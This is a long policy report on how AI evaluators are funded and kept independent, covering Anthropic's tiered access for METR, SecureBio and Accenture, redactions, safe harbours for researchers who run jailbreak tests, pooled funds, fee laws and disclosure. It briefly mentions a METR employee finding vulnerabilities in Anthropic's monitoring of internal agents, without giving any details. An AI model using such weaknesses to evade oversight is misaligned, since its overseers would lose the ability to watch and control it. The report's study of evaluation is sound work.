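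The companies feared that such evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* points out that METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the fear is plausible. According to Reuters' sources, a company could have its employees watch the evaluators at work, or forbid the evaluators to work inside a competitor at the same time.

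Both precautions would have drawbacks. An engineer who thinks a safety test was careless is less likely to tell an evaluator if a colleague is listening. A ban on working inside two companies would make each evaluator more dependent on the company it chose, and companies would have to divide a small number of qualified evaluators among themselves.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists some other precautions, including background checks, limits on what evaluators may take off the premises, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. It recommends giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. A company that refuses a request for information should tell the evaluator why. The paper also recommends that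 evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, which would make it harder for a company to delay bad news until it no longer mattered.

The paper also gives the best argument for accepting some restrictions, which is that researchers with private access can find problems that others can't. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. No outsider could have done this with a public version of Claude. By contrast, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Better access would have improved that report even if OpenAI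 had kept the same control over the text.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

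Anthropic gives outside evaluators different access and publication rights depending on their tier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those on the highest tier have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

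SecureBio is on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. The French technology site Clubic reported that new evaluators start with less while Anthropic checks whether they can keep information confidential and have the necessary skills and resources.

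A trial period makes sense for work on biological weapons, where a careless publication could be dangerous. But Anthropic decides who passes, so an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to avoid a dispute over its first report. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for promotion and setting a date for the decision. It could also let evaluators on the lowest tier tell readers when Anthropic has refused to approve a report.

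METR is the only evaluator on the highest tier. Six METR employees have Anthropic's hardware, desks in its offices and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

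Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what was redacted. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

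Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and chose what it could see. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, but the developer hires the auditor.

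METR's critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that it isn't really independent of Anthropic because it came out of the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic has ties. No contract could settle this question, because people who share a company's outlook may judge it kindly even without pressure. Readers can check for this bias only by comparing METR's reports on Anthropic with its reports on other developers and with reports by evaluators who have different views.

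OpenAI had also promised to let evaluators work inside the company, but it had not yet presented a plan when Tom's Hardware covered Anthropic's announcement in October.

### Redactions in METR's November report

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their most general conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

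For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That is much broader than the categories it described in October, though the assessment may have had separate terms. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

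The missing evidence matters more here than it would in a test whose results everyone interprets the same way. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Experts could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so readers who see only METR's conclusion have to trust its judgment.

Anthropic's explanation is also believable. Competitors could use a detailed account of which research tasks AI has accelerated, and by how much, to decide which ones to automate first. The evidence about risk may itself be the trade secret here, so a narrow definition of "confidential" would not have solved the problem. Showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator would help, because readers would then have two independent judgments of it.

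Redactions like these would do more harm to research on test methods than to a review like METR's. A government that trusts METR can act on its conclusion about Anthropic without seeing the evidence. But a new test is valuable because other people can use it, and they can't if a company has removed the tasks and scoring rules.

### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the opposite problem, since Accenture accepts payment and has other business with Anthropic. Faculty, which Accenture bought this year, will lead the work, evaluating Anthropic's models, simulating attacks on them, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity.

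Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on it. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This commercial partnership is probably a more serious conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But if Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for banks, that finding would damage a product that thousands of its colleagues are training to install there. The evaluators' open letter against such ties had more than 200 signatories by October.

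Anthropic doesn't claim the arrangement is ideal. It would prefer pooled or government funding, but says this doesn't exist yet and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or report. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. It believes Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help Faculty test the models.

The lack of a pooled fund is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay for embedded evaluators itself, at least for now. It would be a weak reason to pay directly for research on test methods, because the AI Safety Fund and others already support that work. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner as its first paid evaluator. Anthropic could have paid a firm that doesn't sell Claude, although it might have had trouble finding one with enough staff.

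Anthropic's criteria make this choice harder to defend. Its October post says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A strict reader could exclude Accenture because Anthropic pays it, while a lenient one could accept Accenture because it has many other clients. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what share of Faculty's revenue it provides, and whether Faculty's staff earn anything when Accenture sells Claude.

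### Researchers without a contract

Most people who study AI models have no agreement with the developer beyond the standard terms of service. They don't need anyone's approval to publish, but the developer can close their accounts.

A doctoral student who wants to measure how often a chatbot helps with dangerous requests might write 2,000 requests for help with crimes and send them through an ordinary account. The company's automatic monitoring could easily mistake her for a criminal. If the company bans her after 300 requests, she can't finish the study, and she may also lose the account she uses for her other work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as losing access.

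Account bans can distort research even if no one at the company means to suppress it. Suppose five groups test a model with mild requests and find harmful answers 2% of the time. Another five use more aggressive requests and would have found 20%, but the company's monitoring system closes their accounts before they finish. The published average is 2%, but it would have been 11% if all ten groups had finished. Researchers who hear about the bans may choose mild requests from the start.

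A safe harbour would protect researchers who test a model in good faith from lawsuits and bans, as long as they followed rules of conduct set by the company or by law. Longpre and colleagues called for such protection in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group formed at the request of California's governor, also supports it. The group concluded that safe harbours for outside evaluators, together with protection for whistleblowers, could reveal more than developers choose to disclose. It took no position on any particular bill.

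Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Companies have a duty to stop people who are trying to build weapons, and they can't always distinguish them from researchers by their requests. To reduce this risk, a safe harbour could require researchers to register their plans with an independent body before they start. It could also require them to stay away from other people's data, report serious faults to the company first, and wait for a repair before publishing a working attack. Many software companies already have similar rules for outsiders who look for security holes.

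These rules would have to be specific. If the company could decide afterwards what counts as good faith, a researcher with an embarrassing result would have little protection. The rules would also need a deadline for the company's repair. Otherwise, if researchers had to wait for the repair, the company could block publication by never making it. A bounty programme is a poor substitute for such rules, especially for someone who studies jailbreaks, which OpenAI's public programme excludes.

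A company's promise would be quicker to arrange than a law, but the company could withdraw it. A law could stop lawsuits but might not force a company to keep a particular customer unless legislators explicitly required it. Neither would give a researcher an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or any internal records. A safe harbour is therefore most useful for research on models the public can already use, which includes most research on test methods.

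### Who controls the test and who controls the access?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers a framework for comparing these arrangements. It distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. It also covers the terms of access, whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and how independent the evaluator is as a result. An independent evaluator can choose what to test, publish the findings, repeat the test on later models and look for faults without risking its access.

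The researchers applied the framework to twelve African projects, several of which developed benchmarks. In Uganda, Sunbird AI designed its own speech-recognition benchmark and paid for the computing with a foundation grant. The researchers rated its independence as high, and gave the same rating to SAfriSenti, a South African project with no outside funding. SAfriSenti used university hardware and rented some cloud computing, but relied on volunteers to label its data, which limited its size. Uhura, a benchmark of African languages, received only a "partial" rating. African researchers designed it, but they ran it on commercial models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of them had ties to a company that provides models.

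Designing the test was not enough to raise independence above "partial" in any of the twelve projects. The researchers admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

Researchers found a similar pattern in tests that government institutes ran together. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running any models, and the institutes in charge supplied the scoring tools. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili better than almost anyone else involved, but they didn't control the scoring. Experts who write questions for an AI company could also be unable to catch scoring errors if they never see how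 the company grades the answers. Poverty doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Canada's institute also had no documented role in running models.

The paper's categories fit company contracts reasonably well, although it doesn't classify such contracts itself. "Constrained independence" means evaluators control the design and at least some of the infrastructure, and mainly lack money or staff. In "dependent innovation", they design the test but rely on others to run or sustain it. In "extractive collaboration", they contribute work to a project that others mostly design and control.

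| Arrangement | Who decides what to test and how? | Who controls access? | Who can hold back findings? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who download a model and run it themselves | The researchers | The researchers | Nobody | Constrained independence |
| Researchers who use a commercial model without a contract | The researchers, within the terms of service | The company | Nobody, but the company can close their accounts | Dependent innovation |
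| Evaluators under OpenAI's published terms | The evaluators, in open-ended testing | OpenAI | OpenAI, by refusing approval | Dependent innovation |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, within a narrow scope | Anthropic | Anthropic, by refusing approval | Extractive collaboration |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Anthropic, through redactions | Dependent innovation |

Accenture is missing from the table because it and Anthropic were still working out the details in September.

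The categories hide some large differences. The framework puts METR in the same row as a doctoral student with an ordinary account, although METR can read internal records that the student will never see, and the student can publish all of her results. "Extractive" is also a harsh word for SecureBio's position, since SecureBio publishes under its own name and may gain more freedom later. But the framework does identify a weakness that even METR's arrangement shares with the others, which is that METR can't repeat its work on Anthropic's next model without Anthropic's permission.

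A team that develops tests can avoid much of this dependence by writing the test, trying it on models that anyone can download, and publishing the method before signing anything. Under OpenAI's published terms, information that an evaluator already had isn't confidential, so the test should remain the team's own. The team can then sign a contract to run the test on an unreleased model. If the company blocks the result, the public loses that score but still has the test, which could also have been lost if the team had signed first.

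The small laboratory from the beginning of this report doesn't have this choice. It needs an unreleased model to find out whether its sabotage test works, so it has to negotiate the right to publish before it knows what it will find.

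## Which funding arrangements protect independence best?

The small laboratory would have more bargaining power in that negotiation if the company could neither cut the laboratory's budget nor replace it with a friendlier evaluator. Five funding arrangements offer some of this protection. A company can give grants that guarantee the right to publish, or pay into a pooled fund. A third party can assign evaluators to companies. A law can set what each company has to pay. Evaluators can also refuse company money altogether. None of these arrangements by itself gives researchers access to an unreleased model, so even an evaluator with ideal funding may have to negotiate for it.

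| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant with guaranteed publication rights | The findings, once the project has started | The choice of questions and researchers; the hope of another grant |
| Pooled fund | Researchers who annoy one contributor | Subjects that all the contributors would rather avoid; the fund's future, if they stop paying |
| Assignment by a third body | The choice of evaluator | Whatever depends on the third body's own competence and fairness |
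| Levy or fee set by law | The size of the budget | The choice of evaluator, unless the law covers that too |
| Refusal of company money | The budget and the research agenda, against company pressure | Access to models; dependence on donors |

### Direct grants with publication rights

A publication guarantee is the easiest protection to set up, because it takes one clause in a contract and no new institution. Anthropic gave one when it promised not to veto or delay findings from its wellbeing programme. The guarantee stops a company from blocking a bad result after seeing it, but not from interfering earlier in ways that are harder to see. In the earlier example of twenty honest groups, the company that picked the five lowest estimates could have let all five publish freely and still got its low average.

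A grantee who hopes for a second grant also has a reason to go easy on the company. The company can weaken this pressure by paying for a longer period and giving up the power to take the money back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes how Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must consent before a contract ends. Meta therefore can't punish the Board for a decision by cutting that year's budget. But the Board still needs Meta to add money periodically, so the trust only postpones the pressure.

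### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to create a pooled fund, the AI Assessment Fund. They cite the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie also cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was supposed to be auditing.

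In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital expenditure then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million, whereas the AI Safety Fund has collected a little over $10 million since 2023. An independent nonprofit would run the proposed fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report attempts to interfere.

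The formula has a weakness that Koivula and Tlaie don't discuss. A data centre can train models one month and serve ordinary cloud customers the next, so a company could reduce its contribution by classifying half of its data centres as largely unrelated to AI. A developer that rents its computers may have little capital expenditure, and would pay far less than a rival that builds its own. A charge based on the computing used for training, whoever owns the machines, would be fairer but harder to verify.

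The fund would also be voluntary, so companies that disliked its choices could leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, and cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent administration. But the Forum took over that fund when Meridian closed, so a new fund's charter should name an outside successor to its administrator.

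Koivula and Tlaie designed their fund for assessments of particular models. Research on test methods has a closer precedent in the Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, and its research and review committees judge projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two influential studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The reanalysis confirmed the studies' main findings, even though those findings supported stricter air-quality rules that car makers had reason to oppose. An AI version would need a government willing to pay part of the cost, companies willing to fund research that might go against their interests, and reviewers whom neither side could dismiss.

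### Companies pay but don't choose

*Key Institutional Considerations*, published in November 2026, goes further than Koivula and Tlaie by proposing that companies be required to pay. A public or independent body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the companies' fees, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any part in governing the administrator.

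Suppose a company wants to sell schools an AI tutor that needs independent evaluation. The administrator invites bids, and evaluators submit plans that describe what they would test and how. A committee first rules out bidders without the necessary expertise, staff or security, and only then compares prices. The company can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data and when it submits its final assessment, and doesn't need to see the findings to do so. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures would bias it in the other direction.

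This is the most thorough of the five arrangements and has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is indirect. In Gujarat, a package of changes made pollution auditors far more honest. The November proposal resembles that package more closely than an ordinary pooled fund does, because the body that licenses evaluators would also recheck a random sample of their work. A government that adopted only the central payment might benefit much less.

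The plan fits research on test methods less well, because an administrator can assign an evaluator to a finished product but can't assign a researcher to come up with good ideas about problems such as contamination. The paper would therefore set aside one of the fund's five accounts for open, time-limited grants for reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill. Everybody could use the results on equal terms, and the people who reviewed these grants would not decide who won evaluation contracts. Another account would pay for replications, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. This money is badly needed because only one party has reported a result for the great majority of models and benchmarks.

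A single administrator would also have a lot of power. An evaluator that falls out with Anthropic today can still work with OpenAI or Google, but one that fell out with the administrator might have no other customer. To limit this power, the paper proposes a committee with published rules, whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. It also notes that many of the bodies it describes don't exist yet. One of its four authors, Rumman Chowdhury, runs an evaluation organisation that could compete for the fund's money.

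### Fees and laws

American law already makes companies pay for oversight in other fields. Public companies and broker-dealers pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, and face legal action if they don't pay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. A company can't threaten to withdraw a fee that the law requires, so the overseer can plan several years ahead. (Payers keep some influence. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry beforehand.)

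Both systems protect the overseer's budget but leave the companies in charge of the evidence. Public companies still hire their own auditors, and drug companies still design and pay for most trials of their own drugs. The funding effect in drug research has therefore continued alongside the fees. A levy on AI companies would have the same gap if it paid only for a supervisor. To close that gap, legislators would have to spend part of the levy on the tests themselves, as *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes.

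The AI laws that American states have passed so far concentrate on who may evaluate:

- **California's SB 813** lets an evaluator earn an official designation by showing the state that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. It doesn't require any developer to obtain an evaluation.
- **California's AB 1405** requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.
- **Illinois's SB 315** requires large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Qualified professionals must carry it out, but the developer hires them.

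In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. The Code allows exceptions, for instance if the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. It calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. The company appoints the evaluator and normally pays for the evaluation.

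None of these measures creates a common fund or stops the company from choosing its evaluator. SB 813 could still make a fund easier to build, because the fund's administrator would need a list of qualified evaluators to choose from.

### Evaluators that refuse company money

If donors are willing, they can fund an evaluator without a law. METR relies on donations and refuses both company money and gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individual traders at Jane Street, pooled charitable funds, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income.

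METR's first large gift came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would go towards developing methods for testing whether AI systems can act autonomously, and helping companies and governments run the tests. METR's funding has since grown a great deal. Its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months before August 2026, which METR plans to spend on studying autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, testing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

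That sum complicates Koivula and Tlaie's argument that philanthropy is too small to support outside evaluation. It exceeds the $50 million that the biggest spender would have contributed to their fund. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a young team with a promising test for emotional dependence on chatbots can't expect similar support. Commitments are also promises, which donors may pay over several years.

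An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still have very little independence if it lacks the right to publish. METR had independent donors, but it has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and that it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, since it couldn't train GPT-4 further to draw out its abilities and never tested the version that OpenAI released.

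METR still depends on companies for model access and free tokens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats charitable grants and company credits differently because a grantee controls its money for the whole funded period, whereas a provider can usually withdraw credits at any time. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work on auditing by Brundage and colleagues, relies on donations too. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Its backers included foundations and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI and could gain if audits became common. AVERI had also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. METR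 would have refused the donations from current employees. This difference matters less because AVERI mainly works on standards for auditors and doesn't test models itself, but donors' interests could still lead it to set lenient standards.

### Are a few donors a better problem to have?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that donor money in the field is concentrated, and Epoch AI is an extreme example. It lists about $34.6 million in grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, most of it in that final month. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in measuring AI progress, Epoch AI would have to find another funder quickly or shrink.

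For tests that compare companies, depending on a foundation is still better than depending on one of the companies. A foundation's preference for researchers who find danger would tend to raise the measured danger of every company's models, which could leave their ranking unchanged. A company that pays for the same comparison has a reason to change the ranking in its favor. Most foundations also gain nothing from a particular score, but a donor who owns shares in an AI company might. Evaluators should therefore ask donors about such holdings.

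A few like-minded donors could mislead the public about the overall danger of AI roughly as badly as a few companies could. They could also all neglect the same subjects. If three foundations care most about biological weapons and loss of control, a team that wants to test chatbots in Swahili may find nobody to apply to. Government research agencies, development charities and consumer groups would help more than a fourth foundation with the same views, because they want to know different things.

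Donors could make it easier to judge how much an evaluator depends on each of them by letting it publish the amounts they give. Epoch AI lists each large donation. METR publicly names its supporters without giving amounts, so readers can see that it has many donors but not whether two of them supply most of its money.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' open letter

Evaluators currently work without uniform rules, and NPR described the balance of power between them and the companies as lopsided. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to correct this in 2025 with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND. According to Dave and colleagues, the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, which gives it some authority where the Code of Practice is vague.

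The standard's main conditions are:

- **Access.** Evaluators need at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings.
- **Resources and time.** They need enough computing to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Editorial control.** They decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.
- **Conflicts.** Nobody should evaluate a company if they, or a member of their immediate family, directly own shares in it.

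AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for individual evaluations. It can't help a researcher whom no company will admit, because those conditions apply only once there is an evaluation to judge. The rule about shares is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't cover someone who owns no shares in a company and hopes to work there next year.

Under the conditions on commercial ties in the evaluators' open letter of September 2026, a developer could pay an embedded evaluator a flat fee, but could not own it, reward particular findings or have other significant business with it. "Significant" is hard to define, because a contract worth $100 million would be small for Accenture as a whole but very large for Faculty, the part of it that evaluates Claude. The sensible test is to measure the other business against the size of both the whole company and the evaluating unit.

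After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. By the same logic, *Key Institutional Considerations* says that AI evaluators shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This would also be a good rule for some research on testing methods, because a start-up that sells a filter against prompt injection has an obvious reason to design a test that most models fail without the filter.

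The evaluators who wrote these standards stand to benefit from them, since METR and other nonprofits can meet conditions that a large consulting firm can't. That is a reason to ask other people to help write the next version. It doesn't make the conditions wrong, since most of them would also have disqualified Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

### Shares, jobs and large clients

Rules about shares are hard to apply in AI because many of the people who understand the models best used to work for the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often hold shares they can't sell for some time. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with such shares would lose valuable staff. It can instead hire these people and keep them away from their former employer's models until they have sold their shares.

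Loyalty to old colleagues, or the hope of joining new ones, can bias an evaluator, as owning shares can. A cooling-off period reduces that risk, and Brundage and colleagues recommend one for people moving in either direction between industry and audit work. American financial rules require a member of an audit team to wait a year before becoming, for example, the client's finance chief, if the audit firm wants to keep auditing that client. A year is a long time in AI, and a general ban on changing jobs would discourage people from becoming evaluators. A narrower rule would provide most of the benefit. Someone who leaves OpenAI for an evaluation organization could work on Google's models immediately and on OpenAI's after a year. An evaluator who starts discussing a job with OpenAI would stop testing its models that day.

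Accountants also monitor how much of a firm's income comes from one client. Under European Union rules, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company or bank for three years in a row has to warn that client's audit committee. No AI evaluator is subject to such a threshold, and many couldn't stay below it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from five of them would get 20% from each.

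Rotating evaluators limits how long an evaluator and a company have to grow comfortable with each other. Rotation is a weak protection without the other protections. Gujarat's old audit system had a rotation rule, and its audits were still very inaccurate. Rotation also wastes experience, because an evaluator may need months to learn a company's internal systems.

Evaluators depend on the company's employees to speak candidly, but none of these rules protects those employees. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, employees who have read the story may hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, and changing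 how evaluators are funded would not reassure them.

### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to agree on. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to at least signal potential conflicts of interest. Disclosure is meant to let readers allow for a conflict, but experiments suggest that they often don't allow for it enough.

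Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, suggested a figure. Advisers paid more for accurate estimates by the volunteers suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid more for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 when the volunteers knew about this incentive. The volunteers who knew discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of volunteers who knew nothing about the conflict.

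The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. An evaluator could feel the same way after writing "OpenAI funded this research" on the first page.

The comparison with research is imperfect, because the volunteers got only a number from the adviser and couldn't ask how the adviser had reached it. A reader of a good evaluation report can check the tasks, budget and scoring. Disclosure should therefore do less harm when the method is public than when the reader gets only a conclusion, as with much of METR's redacted November report on Anthropic.

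Readers can also be too skeptical of company-funded research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the trials were well designed. If readers of AI research react the same way, a company's grant could make a sound test less influential than it should be, and careful grantees would be distrusted because of other researchers' conflicts of interest.

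In a later, more encouraging experiment, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure seems to work better as a deterrent than as a warning. An evaluator that must publish what share of its budget comes from each company may accept less company money. This works only if the disclosure is specific. Epoch AI's original acknowledgment, which thanked OpenAI for its "support" of FrontierMath, was too vague to act as a deterrent.

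### A $5 million budget and 40% dependence

Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget of $5 million, with $2 million from one AI company and $3 million from foundations. The company's 40% share is well above the level that would trigger a warning in European financial auditing. If the company withdrew, the evaluator might have to lay off two in five of its staff.

Now suppose five companies share the $2 million equally. Each pays $400,000, or 8% of the budget, and the evaluator could survive losing any one of them. If a harsh report carries a 10% risk of losing an offended sponsor, publishing it would cost the evaluator an average of $200,000 with one sponsor, compared with $40,000 with five sponsors if the report offended only one of them.

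But the five AI companies together still supply 40% of the budget. If the evaluator's new test made every company's safeguards look weak, all five might take offence, and if they acted together the average loss would be $200,000 again. Splitting the funding among companies therefore protects criticism of one company much better than criticism of the industry. A rule based only on the largest client's share would not detect this risk, because each company's 8% seems safe.

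To halve the industry's share to 20%, the evaluator could raise another $5 million from other sources, making the companies' $2 million a fifth of $10 million. Or it could cut company money to $750,000 and work with a budget of $3.75 million. The calculation should also include free credits. If the companies gave $500,000 of credits on top of the original $2 million, their real share would be $2.5 million out of $5.5 million, or about 45%.

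If the five companies pay into a pooled fund and the fund pays the evaluator, no company can withdraw its $400,000 from that evaluator, but one administrator controls the whole 40%. The evaluator is better off only if the administrator has less reason to take offence than the companies do, which depends on the fund's terms.

Suppose the evaluator wants the money for three years to develop a new set of hacking challenges. Each company would pay $1.2 million in total, and the main terms could be these:

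| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Payment | Each company pays its full $1.2 million to an independent administrator at the start and can't reclaim it because of a finding. The administrator pays the evaluator every six months for work done, whatever the results. |
| Selection | A panel without AI company staff chooses the project from open applications, and publishes the number of proposals and its reasons. |
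| Research | The evaluator chooses the questions, methods and models, and can change them if it explains why. |
| Publication | The evaluator needs nobody's approval. The companies see the draft 20 business days in advance and may correct facts or ask it to remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. An outside expert settles disagreements within ten days, and the report marks every removal. |
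| Ownership | The evaluator owns the test and publishes the method. No company sees the held-out challenges, and all five receive everything else on the same day as the public. |
| Access and credits | A company that offers early access or credits commits them for the whole project. Its staff may answer the evaluator's questions on agreed subjects without risking their jobs. |
| Conflicts | The evaluator sells nothing else to the five companies. Staff with shares in a company, or who worked there in the past year, don't test its models. |
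| Disclosure | Every publication names the companies and gives the amount, the value of any credits, and their share of the evaluator's budget. |
| Renewal | The panel decides a year before the money runs out, from the quality of the work. The companies have no vote. |

The companies would probably resist the terms on publication and access most. Their lawyers might reasonably refuse to let an outside expert rule on a trade secret in ten days, or to promise access to a model that doesn't exist yet. The evaluator could compromise on access, because it can develop hacking challenges on models that anyone can download. It should not compromise on publication or the held-out challenges. Otherwise, the five companies could delay an unwelcome result, or one of them could gain the advantage that OpenAI had on FrontierMath.
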